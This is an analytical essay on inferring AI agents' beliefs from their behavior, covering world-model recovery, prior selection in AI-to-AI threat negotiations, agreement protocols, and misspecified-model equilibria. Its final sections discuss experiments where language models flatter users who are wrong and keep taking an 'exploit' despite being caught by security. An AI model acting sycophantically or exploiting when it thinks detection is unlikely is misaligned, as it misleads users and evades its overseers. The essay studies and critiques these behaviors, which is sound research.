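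The observer can infer more by watching the AI in several environments, or by learning something about the causes of the outcome. But behavior reveals even less about some of the AI's other beliefs, such as whether a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behavior by a grounded AI is consistent with it believing that group membership makes no difference, so we could never infer from its behavior that it intends to be unfair in this sense.

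### How much error still lets us recover a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtain a more positive result by letting the observer give the agent any goal from a large class and see how it acts. They infer the agent's model of the world from its behavior and goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer an agent's goal from its behavior and a model of the world.

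The result holds for environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's allowed regret.

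If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the theorem guarantees that we can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Longest goals, n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

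The error bound of 0.71 is uninformative, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. Otherwise, long goals can compensate for an agent's frequent failures. But Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect behavior reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

We can apply the proof's idea of either-or goals to the gamble by letting the agent choose between two bets with the same fixed prize. One pays if at most r of 100 plays succeed, and the other pays if more than r do. An agent that thinks success has probability 0.5 switches bets when r reaches 50, and one that thinks it has probability 0.2 switches when r reaches 20. Because the prize is the same, the agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice, so the value of r at which it switches reveals its belief about the gamble.

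Allowing errors makes the answer less precise. With δ = 0.5, an agent may pick the less likely side as long as that side has at least half the chance of the other, so an agent with a belief of 0.5 could change sides anywhere from r = 48 to r = 52. With δ = 0.9, it could change anywhere from 43 to 57. An agent that changes at 45 might think the gamble succeeds 45% of the time, or it might have the right belief and be a poor planner. We can attribute small differences to belief only if we assume that planning errors are small too.

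Richens and colleagues are mainly interested in the true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs. They define competence by actual success, so their theorem doesn't cover an agent whose false beliefs make it fail completely at some goal. But they also describe a version for mistaken agents. If the agent's plans are within δ of the best ones *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. This is a weaker assumption than perfect rationality, but we still have to choose δ before we can separate beliefs from errors.

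The procedure can work in practice even when an agent violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

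### Testing a fitted belief

We can almost always find some belief that fits an agent's past mistakes, so the fit alone is weak evidence that the agent holds that belief. A better test is to fit the belief in one setting, then use it to predict the agent's behavior in a different setting before observing it. The coherence tests on language models are a version of this, because they compare a probability with what the model's other answers imply.

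The rival explanations must predict different choices in the new setting. Suppose we offer an agent a choice between a sure 1 and a gamble on a prize, which we vary from 2 to 20, and find that it starts gambling when the prize passes 8. We infer that it thinks success has probability 1/8, then correctly predict its choices for a hundred other prizes and sure amounts. But we would have made the same predictions if we had assumed risk aversion. To distinguish the two explanations, we could offer the agent a bet on failure.

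The fitted belief should also predict the agent's choices better than a description without beliefs. The rule "it takes the sure thing unless the sure thing is worth less than 0.5" predicts the careless agent's choice for every prize. To describe the same choices with a belief, we would need a probability below 1/4 when the prize is 4 and below 1/100 when it is 100, and these probabilities would not help us predict the agent's choice for the next prize.

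Learned agents are easier to test this way than people because we can run the same network repeatedly from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs, and change only the evidence, the payoffs or the time it has to think. If a belief of 1/8 correctly predicts that the network will bet on failure, and that it will switch to betting on success after seeing 50 successes in 100 plays, we have good reason to correct its behavior by giving it better information. If we need a different probability to explain its behavior after each change, we should look for an error in how it reasons.

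## Learned agents that interact: disagreement, threats and stable mistakes

An experimenter can run one network many times to find out whether its mistakes come from beliefs, but two agents in a negotiation usually get only one chance. Each has to predict what the other will do, and a wrong prediction can hurt both, even if each agent does well on its own. The 1992 theorem for games lets us describe their errors as differing priors, but neither agent's developer chose those priors.

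### The prior selection problem

Suppose two companies each train an agent to negotiate for them. Each agent has private information, such as how much its company would pay to avoid a dispute. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution for such games, each player chooses the best action given its private information and the other players' strategies. This solution normally assumes that the players share a prior over everyone's private information, but two separately trained agents have no particular reason to do so. Developers who want their agents to cooperate have to settle which prior the agents will use, as well as which equilibrium they will play. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems call the choice of prior the *prior selection problem*.

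Choosing a prior may make sense for an agent with limited computing power, even though people don't normally change their beliefs without evidence. The agent's beliefs may be some complicated property of its neural network, and many priors may be reasonable. Experience may not narrow them down much, because agents rarely see each other's private information.

Differing priors are especially dangerous when one agent threatens another. Suppose a threatener demands a payment from a target. Some threateners have committed to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, and the rest are bluffing. The target loses 3 if it pays and 10 if the threat is carried out. If it believes with probability p that the threatener is committed, it expects to lose 10p by refusing, so it pays only if p is above 0.3. Carrying out the threat also hurts the threatener, so it makes the threat only if it expects the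 target to pay.

| Threatener assumes the target believes | Target actually believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | The target pays |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The threatener makes no threat |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | The threatener makes no threat |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | The target refuses, and a committed threatener carries out the threat |

In the last row, the threatener knows whether it is committed, and its only mistake is about what the target believes. With a common prior this outcome can't occur, whether or not the prior is accurate. Differing priors are also harmless if they fall on the same side of 0.3. (The example assumes that bluffers make the same threats as committed threateners. Otherwise any threat would prove commitment, and the target would always pay.)

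### Would agreeing on a prior help?

The developers could agree in advance that both agents will use the same prior. That works if the agents reason correctly from it, but can fail if one of them makes a computation error. Suppose both agents accept that one threatener in ten is committed, and both see a document that is six times as likely to come from a committed threatener as from a bluffer. The correct odds that the threatener is committed are 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, a probability of 0.4, so the threatener expects payment. But the target gives evidence half its proper weight (β = 1/2 in the α, β rule), so it multiplies the prior odds by √6 instead of 6, gets a probability of 0.21 and refuses to pay. The threatener then carries out the threat, even though the agents have the same joint prior.

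The threatener might try to learn from the refusal by treating the target as a correct reasoner with a lower prior, since a prior of 0.043 explains it. If the next document is twelve times as likely to come from a committed threatener, that prior predicts that the target will reach a belief of 0.35 and pay. The target actually reaches 0.28 and refuses again. The assumption that the target distrusts documents would have predicted both refusals, but after one encounter the threatener can't tell which explanation is right.

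Developers could also agree on a procedure instead of a prior. When the stakes are high, both agents would feed the evidence they can both see into the same function, which would return the probability that best fits that evidence by some agreed measure. Averaging the probabilities the agents report would be less reliable, because the target of the threat gains by understating its own. A shared function would fix the error in the example, since neither agent would do its own updating. It wouldn't help a target that receives 0.4, fails to multiply it by 10, and refuses because 0.4 is less than 3.

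One objection is that priors and equilibria are the wrong frame for analyzing these interactions. An agent's best action depends on who its partner is, which it may not know, and a wrong guess can lead to arbitrarily bad results. The partner's prior is only one of the things the agent might not know. If two developers can coordinate closely enough to fix both agents' priors, they could also deploy a single agent instead.

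A more technical part of the objection is that if both agents had accurate Bayesian beliefs about each other, the first agent would need beliefs about itself, because its beliefs about the second would include the second's beliefs about it. Game theorists avoid this regress by starting from a shared set of possible worlds, each of which includes the agents' states of mind. Each agent's beliefs about the other's beliefs then follow from its prior over those worlds.

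Defenders of the prior selection problem reply that someone still has to specify that prior, which is the original problem. They also think the formal version is useful because it shows that ideal Bayesian reasoning wouldn't remove the difficulty. Developers may be unable to coordinate on deploying a single agent but still able to agree on rules for a few dangerous situations.

The objection seems right for computation errors. The threatener in the example needed to know that the target would refuse, but it didn't need to share the target's prior. A record of how the target had responded to earlier documents would have been more useful than a statement of its prior.

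### How long it takes to reach agreement

The agents could also try to talk their way to agreement. Aumann's theorem implies that correct reasoners with a common prior will eventually succeed, but it doesn't say how long this takes. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that they need only about

1/(δε²)

messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 0.1 with probability 95%, for example, they need about 2,000 messages. The number doesn't depend on how much each of them knows, and messages of two bits each are enough.

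The argument uses an imaginary eavesdropper who hears every message but knows nothing else. The eavesdropper adopts Alice's estimate when she announces it, then switches to Bob's when he announces his. So if Alice and Bob differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the eavesdropper's estimate moves by more than ε with at least that probability. By the martingale property, each move raises the average square of the estimate by the average square of the move, which is at least δε². Since the estimate is between 0 and 1, its average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such moves.

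Correct reasoners talk to each other very differently from people. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. After she tells him her estimate, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%. If she expects him to move only to 15%, out of politeness, the two aren't correct reasoners with a common prior.

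Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two agents that ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate is roughly correct. Agreement may also have little practical value. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that exchange opinions about the best action, and finds that the value of agreeing decays exponentially with the game's communication complexity (roughly, how many bits the players must exchange to solve it).

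Aaronson also considers agents with limited computing power. They can evaluate the quantity in question in any given state and sample states from their own initial beliefs or each other's. Each agent samples what the other might know, then what the other would think the first might know, and so on, with one level for every message. The agents add random noise to their messages to mask small errors in their estimates. By Aaronson's standard, they successfully simulate perfect Bayesians if a referee with unlimited computing power can hardly tell the difference.

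The number of samples and evaluations still doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even with ε = δ = 1/2, a very weak form of agreement, the bound is more than 2^36,864. Aaronson expects better methods could reduce this a great deal, partly because real agents can probably take earlier messages into account when they sample. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that we should look again at where differences in priors come from.

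That conclusion covers only some kinds of limited agent. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes Aaronson's result as reducing agreement to computing and sampling from correct posteriors. An agent with few but unbiased samples can improve its estimate by drawing more. A target with β = 1/2 samples from the wrong distribution, so drawing more only brings its estimate closer to the wrong answer. The eavesdropper argument also fails for this target, because an eavesdropper who reasons correctly would not adopt its estimate.

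### Agreement without a common prior

If we treat such errors as differing priors, the relevant results are those of Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, who drops the common prior assumption because AI systems can't be expected to start with the same priors as everyone they work with. For N fully rational agents, M tasks and at most D possible states per task, he proves that a number of messages of order

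MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

is enough. For two agents and one task, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²). The agents first exchange messages until their information is so detailed that some common prior fits all of their posteriors, which accounts for the term with D. They then continue as in Aaronson's protocol.

For a task with thirty yes-or-no facts, the first term is about a billion, whereas agents with a common prior need about 2,000 messages for the same precision. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi reports further slowdowns that are exponential in the number of states, agents and tasks.

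These are upper bounds, so they don't show that differing priors must require this much communication. Nayebi also proves that in some cases any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. The agents in the example that proves this lower bound have a common prior, so it shows that agreement among many agents on many tasks takes many bits, but not whether differing priors add to that number. With two agents and one task, the lower bound is only about log(1/ε) bits, and it is not known where between that and D the true requirement lies.

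We also can't apply the upper bound to faulty reasoners by rewriting their errors as priors, because Nayebi's agents update correctly on every message. A replacement prior that reproduces an agent's response to the evidence so far may not reproduce its response to the next message, as the threatener found with the second document. And if two agents already have the same prior and the same evidence, neither has any facts left to report. They disagree about the calculation, much as in Hanson's theorem on agents who can't compute exactly.

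### Mistakes that survive learning

Experience, like conversation, can fail to correct an error. A target that believes a threatener is committed with probability 0.4 always pays, so it never finds out which threats were bluffs and sees nothing that contradicts its belief. If only one threatener in ten is committed, it loses 3 each time it pays, but would lose only 1 on average by refusing.

A mistake can also survive evidence against it. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for players whose models of the world may all be wrong. Each player has a set of models, which give probabilities for the consequences of each action. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*,

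- each player's strategy is the best one given that player's belief, and
- each player's belief gives weight only to the models in their set that come closest to the true probabilities, when everyone plays their equilibrium strategies.

The closest model here is the one whose KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions the player takes, is smallest. If every player's set contains the truth, Nash equilibrium is a special case. Otherwise, players settle on the closest model in their set, and which model is closest depends on their actions.

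Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a simple example to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. An agent seeks approval by either agreeing with the user or correcting them. It believes that agreeing earns approval with probability θ and that correcting earns it with probability 1 − θ. It can learn θ, but its model rules out the possibility that users like both replies, or neither.

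If the true approval rates are s for agreeing and h for correcting, and the agent agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

θ = πs + (1 − π)(1 − h)

Suppose s = 0.6 and h = 0.8, so correcting is better. Always agreeing and always correcting are both equilibria. An agent that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, infers that correcting would earn approval only 40% of the time, and continues to agree. An agent that always corrects learns θ = 0.2 and continues to correct.

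Now suppose the first agent corrects the user in one case out of five. It observes that corrections earn approval 80% of the time, but θ is now 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, so it still rates agreeing slightly higher. More data of the same kind will make it more certain. It comes to favor correcting only if it corrects users in more than a quarter of cases.

Leaving out the boundary cases, the theorem of Xu and colleagues gives four kinds of long-run behavior:

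| True approval rates | Agent with the one-number model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting above 1/2, agreeing below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Agreeing above 1/2, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above 1/2 | Settles on either | Chooses whichever earns more |
| Both below 1/2 | Keeps switching | Chooses whichever earns more |

In the last case, the agent is disappointed by whichever reply it tries and concludes that the other must be good. Neither reply is an equilibrium, but both are *Berk–Nash rationalizable*, a weaker condition that covers behavior that cycles as well as behavior that settles down.

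### Does this explain what language models do?

Xu and colleagues claim that sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception are rational behavior under a misspecified model, not errors. They tested six language models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The weights stayed fixed, and the models learned only from a record of recent results in the prompt.

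In the sycophancy experiment, a user asserted something false, such as that the earth is flat. The model chose to agree with the user or correct them, then received a random score of 0 or 1. The researchers varied the probability of a 1 for each choice. Each run had 50 steps, and the model saw its last ten results. The outcomes resembled those in the table. Models reliably corrected the user when correcting was usually rewarded and agreeing usually wasn't. Their behavior varied a lot between runs when both were usually rewarded, and they switched between agreeing and correcting most often when neither was.

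This is a better test than fitting a belief to one mistake, because a single assumption predicts four patterns. The researchers compare it with an agent that already knows the true approval rates, and the data do count against that agent. But a much cruder rule, with no beliefs at all, predicts similar patterns. Suppose a model repeats any reply that scored 1 and switches after any reply that scored 0:

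| Approval rate for agreeing | Approval rate for correcting | Share of replies that agree | Share of steps with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 90% |

In the third row, the rule keeps the same reply for ten steps on average. Xu and colleagues measured sycophancy over only the last ten or so steps of each run, so some runs would look almost entirely sycophantic and others almost entirely honest. An agent with a correct model but a short memory could also get stuck in sycophancy, because after ten agreements in a row it no longer has a record of the reward for correcting.

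The experiment therefore doesn't exclude a computation error. A more direct test would be to show an agent a history in which both replies usually earned approval, then ask it how likely each is to earn approval next time. If it has the one-number model, its two answers must add up to 1. If it can represent the two rates separately, it would give two high numbers, and if it still chose the worse reply, the error would be in how it uses those estimates.

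The deception experiment offered the model a safe 10 or an "exploit" that paid 100 if it succeeded and −100 if security caught it. The exploit is worth more if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. In the theory, the agent can believe only in chances within some fixed range. When the true chance is above 0.45, Xu and colleagues prove that

- if the whole range is below 0.45, the agent always exploits, however often security catches it;
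- if the range includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium, but exploiting remains rationalizable; and
- if the whole range is above 0.45, the agent is always honest.

The paper infers that deception depends on the agent's possible beliefs and not on the size of the penalty, but the penalty also matters because it helps set the threshold of 0.45. If the penalty were −1,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.08. An agent that can believe the chance of being caught is anything up to 0.1 always exploits at the original penalty. At the higher penalty, it would stop after being caught often enough, because it would then expect to lose 10 by exploiting. A large enough penalty would therefore deter any agent that can believe there is some risk of being caught.

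The researchers set the range of beliefs by instruction. They told the overconfident agent that its estimate of the risk was below 10% and that it rarely updated this estimate, "even after failures". It kept exploiting at nearly every step even as detection became certain. The pessimistic agent almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. But its prompt also said that safety was its highest priority, so its goal may explain its behavior just as well as its belief does. These results show that language models can act on a belief they are given, but not that models that deceive people without such instructions have a similar belief.

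The third prompt is more useful for finding computation errors. Its instructions were to estimate the risk from the observed frequency, but to keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. If security catches every exploit, the model's estimate should be 0.6 as long as one attempt is still in its ten-step history, and another exploit is then worth −20. A model that followed the prompt and calculated correctly would exploit at most once in eleven steps. Xu and colleagues report that these agents often continued to exploit to some extent when the risk was above 0.45. The belief in the prompt can explain this only if the agents waited until their earlier failures had dropped out of the history, which could be checked in the records of individual steps.

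The diagnosis matters because Xu and colleagues propose to make AI systems safe by limiting what they can believe. They suggest, among other things, a separate risk-assessment module that can't output a risk estimate below some minimum. This would deter an agent that exploits because it underestimates the risk, but not one that estimates the risk correctly and then miscalculates what the exploit is worth. It could also backfire when agents interact. If developers built the target in the threat example so that it could never put the chance of commitment below 0.31, no threatener would have to carry out a threat against it, but it would also pay every threatener who was bluffing.
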